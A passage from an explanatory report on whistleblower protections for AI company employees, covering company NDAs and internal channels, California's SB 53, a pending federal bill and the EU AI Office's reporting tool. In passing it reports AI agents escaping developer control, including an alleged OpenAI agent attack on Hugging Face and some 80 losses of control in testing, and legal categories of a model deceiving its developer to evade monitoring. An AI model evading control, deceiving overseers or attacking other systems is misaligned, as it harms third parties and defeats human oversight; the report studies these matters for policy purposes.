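In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, published companies' survey answers about such clauses. OpenAI said its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public statements but not internal reports or reports to regulators. It said it used non-disparagement agreements only in specific cases, where the company and the employee had agreed not to criticise each other. Google DeepMind also reported clauses that restrict only public disclosure, which is consistent with the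 lifetime clause its British researchers were protesting a year later. Anthropic said its agreements had no clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns.

Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive who wrote a critical memoir about the company. Meta obtained an order that stops her from disparaging it, and a British member of Parliament said she faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The Future of Life Institute reports Meta's defence as being that she signed the agreement voluntarily, which could also have been said of anyone who signed OpenAI's exit papers to keep their equity.

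An employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret also risks a lawsuit from the company and criminal charges. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity from both if the disclosure meets two conditions:

- The person makes it "in confidence to a Federal, State, or local government official", directly or indirectly, or to an attorney.
- She makes it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

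The AI tester in the opening example would meet the first condition if she took her results in confidence to an official at a federal health agency. She would not meet it by giving them to a journalist or a safety non-profit, and probably not by giving them to a foreign government's AI institute.

The second condition is harder for her to meet, because she is warning about a danger and knows of no law against the release. The violation only has to be "suspected", so she does not have to be right about the law. If she suspected the company of misleading its investors about the model, the immunity could cover disclosing the same results. But the company could use the word "solely" to argue that her real purpose was to stop the release. Even if she won that argument, the immunity would protect her only from liability for disclosing the secret, not from dismissal.

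Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that they could lose lucrative future payouts. OpenAI's reversal in 2024 protected vested equity, but employees normally lose unvested equity when they leave. Based on the pay figures that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic, an engineer dismissed two years before her equity finished vesting would lose roughly $490,000 to $640,000. If she holds an H-1B visa, a common permit for skilled foreign workers in the United States, she generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country.

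### Internal channels at five companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all say they have internal channels. SB 53 now requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous channel, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the non-profit that Koch runs, has campaigned since July 2025 for companies to publish the policies behind these channels. By January 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had done so, and Anthropic's policy covered only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks.

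The table draws on the two published policies, the companies' codes of conduct and their survey answers. Outsiders cannot check most of those answers.

| Company | Public document | Who may report | Anonymity | Who handles reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Employees, contractors and others providing services | Yes, with two-way messages | Compliance team, with other teams for some misconduct |
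| Anthropic | Policy on RSP breaches | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Yes, through NAVEX | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Current and former employees, contractors, research partners and suppliers | Yes, with technical protection | Board or audit committee, compliance or legal department, and HR |
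| Meta | Code of conduct | Employees | Yes, through an integrity line | Full procedure not public |
| xAI | One-sentence statement | Employees | Yes, but no technical protection specified | Compliance or legal department |

OpenAI's current policy, dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), sets out two ways to handle a report. An allegation of misconduct goes to an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a law or a company policy. An "AI Safety Concern", such as weak safeguards against a known risk, goes to the Compliance team, which consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Compliance can refer the concern to senior leadership or the board's safety committee. Under the policy, this review is "not considered a formal investigation".

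The tester's report would probably go to Compliance as a safety concern. If OpenAI's leaders had already seen her results and released the model anyway, Compliance could conclude that the right people had made an informed decision and close the case. She might get an investigation if she alleged that someone had intentionally broken a safety policy, but an employee who finds a breach often cannot tell whether it was intentional.

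She also has to be careful with her evidence. The policy treats taking documents outside OpenAI's IT system as theft "unless protected by law", and lists leaks to the media as misconduct. Under the policy, she may report to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first. But if she copies her test results to show to an official, the legal exception may depend on whether she suspects a violation of law, the same condition that limits her immunity under trade secret law.

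Under Anthropic's policy, she would have a clearer complaint if the release breached the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), her report would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at the time Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company. He would understand the results, but he also has a stake in the company's success. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other channels, one for emergencies and one for general suggestions.

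A channel for reporting breaches of company rules covers only what those rules cover. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development when it revised the RSP in 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged it to reverse the change. An employee who thinks the company should have paused may now have no breach to report, although the danger is the same.

Google DeepMind described the most generous procedure in the survey. It said it acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reports the outcome within 90, and that the person who filed the report may go to a regulator if the company misses a deadline. In its own scoring, however, the Future of Life Institute gave Google 0 out of 10 for prompt acknowledgement and 2 out of 10 for feedback within three months, possibly because it found no such deadlines in the published documents. An employee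 deciding whether to trust the channel needs to see these deadlines in the policy itself, where she can hold the company to them.

xAI's channel is the narrowest. The company said its policy covers only violations of law, and it explained in July 2025 that it kept the policy private because it applied only to employees, according to the Future of Life Institute. That is a weak reason for secrecy, since OpenAI's policy also concerns the people who work for it. The same month, anonymous insiders told Business Insider about "Project Skippy", in which xAI asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its Grok model. They were worried about how the company might use their likenesses. Unless the project was illegal, the internal channel did not cover their complaint.

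OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all told the institute that their investigators could examine senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. This was the best of the survey's three possible answers, and no public evidence confirms the companies' claims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found little sign of similar independence in the safety frameworks of 12 developers, seven of which scored zero for involving internal auditors. The frameworks are separate from the whistleblowing policies, so these findings do not contradict the survey answers, but they are a reason to ask for evidence.

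The best evidence would be records of what happened to past reports. In 2025, AIWI's *AI Companies* found that no major AI company published figures on its channel's effectiveness, whereas 54% of the 70 Dutch firms in one study published whistleblowing statistics. Anthropic has since committed to monitoring its system and having it reviewed, but AIWI could not say what Anthropic would measure or whether it would publish the results. A count of reports would not be enough, as Wells Fargo's 700 complaints showed. The figures would also have to cover what the company changed and how many people left after making a report.

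AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know about their company's system or did not understand it. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask. Another said managers automatically learned which employees had taken training on the internal process. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblower charity. The obstacles they described are therefore plausible, but it is unclear how common they are.

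### AIWI's reviews of OpenAI's policy

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) evaluates the three-page policy that OpenAI published in October 2024 and gives a preliminary view of its 13-page replacement. AIWI and a group of outside specialists found seven faults in the first version that could deter a well-informed insider:

- OpenAI's lawyers had a large role in handling reports, although their duty is to protect the company.
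- There was no evidence of independent oversight or supervision by the board.
- OpenAI published no measures of whether the system worked.
- The reporter had no right to hear what happened to her report.
- She probably could not enforce the promise of no retaliation, because standard at-will terms let the company dismiss her.
- She could not tell which reports would lead to an independent investigation.
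- She could not tell who would learn her name.

The 2024 policy was especially weak on product launches. It said that concerns about business decisions, including launches, should go to the teams responsible for those subjects (OpenAI, 2024). A tester's objection to a launch could therefore have gone to the people who had approved it.

AIWI sent its findings to OpenAI before publishing them, and OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy, so it is unclear how much AIWI influenced the revision. In its preliminary review, AIWI judged that the new version at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It welcomed the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety concerns, and the new deadlines.

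The credit given to OpenAI for deadlines seems generous, because its policy sets them out for reports of misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge those reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises only to tell the reporter when the review is over. The misconduct procedure also says that OpenAI "may" follow up after 30 to 45 days to check for retaliation, but doesn't commit it to doing so.

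AIWI still found no right of appeal and no way for a dissatisfied reporter to go straight to the board's safety committee. Outside the European Union, the policy does not promise to ask for reporters' consent before sharing information that could identify them. The 2024 policy forbade staff to try to identify an anonymous reporter. The main text of the new policy omits this ban and states instead that the company has no access to metadata that would reveal the reporter's identity. That helps against a technical search, but a colleague could still identify the reporter by recognising the details of a test described in the report.

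AIWI cautions that these faults do not make OpenAI's system worse than its competitors'. A company that keeps its policy private is harder to criticise. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored the quality of the companies' policies out of 10, giving Google 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. By July 2026 Meta had answered the survey, and the institute called its policy scores "reasonable" but said the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined them.

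AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally. It cites research by Kohn and others that internal reporters account for over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The share is high partly because most people try internal channels first, including about three-quarters of those who received SEC awards in 2021, so it does not show that internal reporting is nine times as risky. It is also high because an employer cannot punish someone for a tip it never hears about, and that is a good reason for an employee to be cautious about telling her employer first.

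### The dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in the same month it adopted its new policy. According to Sayidali and colleagues, in the weeks before her dismissal she had objected to a product launch she considered risky and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She flatly denies the accusation. The public evidence does not show which account is right.

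The timing fits both accounts. A company that wanted to silence her might have acted within weeks, but a genuine discrimination complaint against her could have arrived at the same time by coincidence. Both accounts could also be partly true, if the company took the complaint more seriously because she had become inconvenient.

Telling these possibilities apart would require the complaint against her, the investigator's notes, the messages among the managers who decided to dismiss her, and records of how OpenAI treated other people accused of something similar. OpenAI holds nearly all of this and has a good reason not to publish it, since the colleague who complained deserves confidentiality too. The dismissed employee could ask for the documents in a lawsuit, but many companies make employees agree in advance to private arbitration.

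Even if she had proved that OpenAI dismissed her for objecting to the launch, she could still have lost under California's general whistleblower statute if she had objected only because the launch was dangerous, not because it was unlawful. OpenAI's own policy forbids retaliation over safety concerns whether or not they involve a violation, but AIWI doubts that employees can enforce it in court.

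Anonymity helps protect a reporter from dismissal, but it can also weaken her case if she is dismissed. The company could say it did not know who had made the report, and so could not have dismissed her because of it. She would then have to show that someone had worked out her identity.

Retaliation short of dismissal leaves even less evidence. One insider told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". OpenAI's policy forbids isolating people or singling them out for raising a concern, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. An employee who receives a poor review after reporting a danger would have to show that the feedback was dishonest, and her manager may be the only other person who knows her work well enough to judge.

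## California's frontier AI law and the pending federal bill

An employee may have a legal claim even if she doubts that she could enforce her company's promise not to retaliate. For most people who work on frontier models in the United States, the main protection is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. It forbids employers to punish an employee for reporting a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or within the company. It also forbids company policies that prevent such reports. LawAI considers the statute strong, except that it does not cover dangers that involve no violation of law, as in the opening example.

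Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill, and the new law took effect in January 2026. It narrows the gap by protecting some employees who warn of a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken a law. It also makes some risky conduct unlawful, so any employee can report that conduct under section 1102.5.

The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. It places most duties on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance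 with the framework.

A large developer that ignores its own framework now faces a penalty in California, and a recruiter or an engineer who reports the breach can rely on section 1102.5. But the developer still writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

### Which employees and which dangers

SB 53's own protection covers a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The AI tester in the opening example clearly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the company's servers and comes across the same results probably does not. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

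A covered employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident notices, is not on this list. If she wrote to that office about a danger, she would have to rely on section 1102.5, which would protect her only if she was reporting a violation.

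She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Besides the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the definition of catastrophic risk requires that the incident involve a model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
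- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The tester's results fit the first description. The law excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, so her company might argue that the model was only repeating textbooks. But she does not have to be right about that, as long as her belief was reasonable.

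A colleague who tested for other dangers might have no such protection. LawAI, criticising an earlier draft of SB 53, gave the example of a model that provides extremely effective guidance on making conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. That draft set the threshold at 100 casualties. Legislators later halved the number but did not add conventional explosives to the list of weapons, so the criticism still applies. The definition would almost certainly also exclude the child-safety concerns of the executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026.

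### The anonymous channel and the remedies

A developer may not use a contract or company policy to prevent a covered employee from making these reports, so the tester's NDA cannot bar her from reporting, at least to the listed recipients. But SB 53 does not expressly give her immunity from trade secret claims, and the federal immunity still applies only if she suspects a violation of law.

Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. The monthly updates go further than OpenAI's published policy on safety concerns. The quarterly reports to directors could prevent a repeat of what happened at Wells Fargo,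 where the board learned late of the mass dismissals.

The channel is open to any covered employee who believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. The ban on retaliation has a higher standard, protecting only employees with reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with an honest but poorly founded suspicion can therefore use the channel and still lack SB 53's protection if her managers identify her.

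If the company retaliates, the law makes the motive easier to prove. Suppose it dismisses the tester three weeks after her report and says she was often late. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. This demanding standard shifts much of the burden to the company, which holds the records.

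She can also ask a court for a temporary order, such as one stopping the dismissal while the case continues. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from reporting, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The Wells Fargo manager waited nearly seven years for an order to reinstate him, so quick relief could matter more to her than a larger payment later, especially if her visa depends on her job. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers. SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, and its civil penalties do not apply to retaliation.

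### Notices of critical safety incidents

SB 53 also requires mandatory notices from the companies themselves. A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

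1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

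Only the fourth category covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until somebody was hurt. SB 53 leaves out most near misses, which provide most of the value of NASA's aviation reporting system. A dangerous test result like the tester's is not an incident either, whereas section 8(e) can require a chemical company to report even preliminary results.

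It is doubtful whether OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was reportable. No deaths or injuries are known, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion, so only the fourth category could plausibly apply. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether their conduct showed a greater risk of catastrophe. In the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), a technology industry association objected that SB 53 would make companies prepare for "hypothetical risks" instead of actual harms. The law's definition of an incident has nearly the opposite fault, because it may exclude a real attack on another company for being too small.

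After the attack, OpenAI proposed a stricter law that would require developers in California to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would also address a weakness in the 15-day deadline, which starts only when the developer discovers an incident. In November 2026, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

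Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal, which Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center describes as confidential. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Incident reports, these summaries and covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state bodies after considering the risk to trade secrets and security.

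SB 53 does not give Cal OES any power to inspect a company's records or order the company to make changes. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty applies only to large ones.

### Counts and enforcement so far

No official count of incidents or employee reports is public yet. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. Both summaries must be anonymised and aggregated. Few companies are large enough to be covered, so even a short description of an incident could identify the developer. If the offices publish only totals for that reason, outside researchers will not see the individual reports, much like the surgeons who searched the FDA's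 public database for stapler faults.

The state's first major case over an AI incident seems to rest on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law as the grounds and does not mention SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 provides only for capped penalties, which may be one reason he sued under other laws.

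Bonta had already opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI's records later that month. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the complaint describes OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", together with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has tested the allegations. SB 53 would protect a safety employee who told Bonta which documents to insist on, if she reasonably believed that OpenAI had violated SB 53.

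### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The act leaves employee protection to the state's general whistleblower law, which already covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor might find incidents that the company missed or left out. Illinois also has a general whistleblower law, which LawAI describes as protecting any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee in Chicago who warned the authorities about the explosives model could therefore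 have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal law could remove these differences between states. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and the House has a companion bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), including Koch, give the most detailed analysis of the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They support it but want Congress to strengthen it.

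The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten 50 people or $1 billion in property.

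| | California Labor Code 1102.5 | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees in California | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Violations of law | Federal, state and local | SB 53 itself | Federal law connected with AI |
| Dangers that break no law | Not covered | Catastrophic risks only | Substantial and specific dangers, if the company fails to respond appropriately |
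| External channels | Government agencies | Attorney General and federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

Employees could not sign away their rights under the bill, and a company could not use an arbitration agreement signed in advance to keep a retaliation claim out of court. The company also could not enforce an NDA against someone who had made a protected disclosure. Gitau and colleagues want to add a ban on discouraging people from reporting, modelled on the SEC rule that KBR broke.

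An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and her legal costs. She would generally have six years to bring a claim. As under SB 53, she would need to show only that her report contributed to the company's action.

How much a well-paid engineer can recover depends heavily on whether lost pay includes unvested equity, which courts have not settled. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to explicitly count unvested equity as lost pay, forbid retaliation through a person's visa status, and let courts grant relief before a case ends, as SB 53 does.

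The bill sets no fine for retaliation, so a company that lost a retaliation case would owe money only to the employee. Gitau and colleagues propose a penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. The bill also offers no rewards to whistleblowers.

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

Gitau and colleagues' main objection to the bill's wording concerns dangers that break no law. The general whistleblower law for federal employees protects those who reasonably believe they are disclosing a substantial and specific danger. The AI bill also requires that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger, a condition Gitau and colleagues have not found in any other federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate,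 and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

The objection is a little overstated, because the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The condition may also be justified, since an outside report may add little if the company has found a danger and is fixing it properly. The wording gives employees a reason to let the company act first.

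But even a reasonable belief requires some knowledge of what the company has done, which employees often lack. The tester may know that the model helped with a weapon but not whether another team has since added a filter. The condition also makes early warnings risky. An engineer who expects agents to escape from next week's test cannot yet say that the company has failed to respond. Gitau and colleagues propose deleting the condition, which would leave a standard that courts have interpreted for three decades. This seems right, because an employee who waits to see whether the company's response is adequate may report too late, and a report about a danger the company is already fixing just takes some of an agency's time.

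### Outside evaluators

Developers often let independent organisations test their models before release. A researcher at one of them may learn that the developer has published only the favourable results, or designed a test to understate what the model can do. She works for the testing organisation, which often has a partnership with the developer rather than a paid contract. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the federal bill would not protect her if she reported the developer. SB 53 has a similar gap because it covers only the developer's employees.

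Congress has closed a gap in whistleblower coverage before. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covered employees of contractors. Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and to extend the ban on retaliation to any company that can influence that person's work through a contract.

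A developer can punish an outside evaluator without dismissing anyone, by refusing to let her organisation test the next model. Much of this access is voluntary, so if a refusal could lead to a lawsuit, some developers might never invite outside testers. That is a reason to combine the protection with compulsory outside testing. The protection should still cover evaluators, because they are among the few people outside the company who could contradict its published results.

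### The attempt to pass the bill in September 2026

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote, but any senator can block it by objecting. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November.

Earlier that month, an objection from Senator Rand Paul had blocked a different AI bill, which would have required developers to install an emergency "kill switch". He said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). This argument is weaker against a whistleblower law, which does not regulate how companies build anything and would help Congress learn about the technology.

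Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, including 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the whistleblower bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Its sponsors include Democrats such as Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, so the change of majority need not hurt its chances.

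### The FRONTIER Act and state law

Congress is also considering a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, that could displace much of SB 53. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. Developers of the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to reviews by independent organisations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). An under secretary in the Department of Commerce would license the reviewers. The bill would also give the commerce secretary a power with no equivalent at Cal OES. The secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

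The FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger draft that would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. The draft would also displace a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content.

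It is less clear whether SB 53's protection for employees, which is part of the state's Labor Code, would survive. If it did not, and Congress had not passed the whistleblower bill, the tester could lose her protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Section 1102.5 should survive because it is a general employment law, and would protect her if she reported a breach of the new federal duties.

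Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, note that by the end of November 2026 Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are less strict. Her version would also require developers to report more safety incidents. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

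## The European Union's reporting tool for the AI Act

In the European Union, employees of a frontier developer can report to the European Commission's AI Office, a regulator that specialises in AI. The office enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, against companies that provide general-purpose models. It opened an external channel for insiders on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). People who reported breaches of the AI Act could not count on EU law to protect them from retaliation until 2 August 2026, when the EU's Whistleblower Directive began to cover them.

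### How the tool works

Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use the tool, according to the European Commission's official page, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. That includes former employees, contractors, shareholders and board members, whereas SB 53 mainly protects staff who work on risk. The tool also takes reports about AI systems that the Office supervises directly. These are mainly systems built by the company that made the underlying model, or built into a very large online platform or search engine, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* from Latvia's central bank. A national authority would usually oversee hiring software from a small company.

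Suppose the AI tester in the opening example works in Dublin for an American developer. She can write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out her name. The tool gives her an encrypted inbox, where she can answer the Office's questions anonymously. Unlike NASA, the Office can keep asking questions for as long as she checks the inbox.

The AI Office has promised to confirm receipt of a report within 7 working days and to tell the whistleblower within 14 whether the case falls within its powers, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it should tell the whistleblower what it has done. According to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (AIWI, 2025), only three members of staff receive reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third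 parties. AIWI advised the Office on the tool's policies, so it is not a disinterested source, but it acknowledges that it cannot verify how the protections work in practice.

Members of the public can use a separate complaints tool, but they must give their names and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that companies building products on another company's model can also complain about that company.

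There is no public figure for how many reports the whistleblower tool has received, and the Commission has not publicly attributed any investigation to a report made through it. The Directive requires national governments, but not the AI Office, to send the Commission yearly statistics on reports and their outcomes if these are available centrally.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

The Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can require the tester's employer to produce documents, and can fine the company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the documents do not settle the matter, the Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. This gives it a considerable advantage over most recipients of reports in earlier cases, because its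 evaluators could try the tester's jailbreaks on the model and see whether they got the same help with a biological weapon.

The Office sent its first requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq gives it as the 29th. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. There is no public sign that a whistleblower prompted any of them. A company can leave a damaging result out of its answer, as DuPont did in 1997, but the omission is much easier to catch if an insider can name the missing test.

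A company that breaks the rules on general-purpose models faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €5 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €150 million, far above the cap in SB 53. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than major fines in the first year.

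The Office has few people to do this work. Stan (2026) counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models shortly before enforcement began, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission told the European Parliament that the Office had over 140 staff, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. On either count, a volume of tips like the SEC's would quickly take specialists away from testing models.

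### Protection under the Whistleblower Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to people who report breaches of the Act, as the German trade article *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit* explains. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, so the tester in Dublin would normally rely on the Irish law that implements the Directive.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel. Both companies and national authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days. Companies must give feedback within three months of acknowledging it, and authorities within three months, or six in justified cases. Governments should encourage people to report internally first if that is safe and likely to work, but the tester may go straight to an authority.

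The Directive protects an employee whether she reports to her employer or to a national authority, whereas the US Dodd-Frank Act did not protect Paul Somers because he had told only his managers. The Directive also gives a report to an EU body, such as the AI Office, the same protection as a report to a national authority.

If the company dismisses her, she only has to show that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the company retaliated, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Under SB 53, an employee must first show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The Directive also lists bad performance reviews and ostracism as forms of retaliation, which could help someone whose managers punish her without dismissing her.

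The Directive protects outside evaluators better than the pending American bill would. It covers people who learn of a breach at another organisation through their work, and it also protects the organisation that employs them. A developer therefore may not cancel an evaluator's contract because one of her reports reached the authorities. It is less clear what a court would do if there were no contract and the developer stopped offering her organisation new models to test.

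#### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

Article 21(2) of the Directive frees the tester from liability for breaking "any restriction on disclosure of information", including an NDA, if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. Article 21(7) gives her the same defence if the company sues her over trade secrets. Article 24 prevents the company from removing or limiting these rights by contract, including through an agreement to settle disputes by private arbitration.

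The immunity in the US Defend Trade Secrets Act is narrower, because it covers only confidential disclosures to American officials or lawyers about suspected violations of law.

The Directive also protects the tester from liability for obtaining the documents, unless she committed a separate crime to get them, such as hacking. But the disclosure has to be necessary, so she could probably send the AI Office her test results but would struggle to justify sending the model's weights.

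#### Going public

The tester can take her results to the public and keep her protection in any of these situations:

- She has reported to an authority, with or without trying the internal channel first, and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline.
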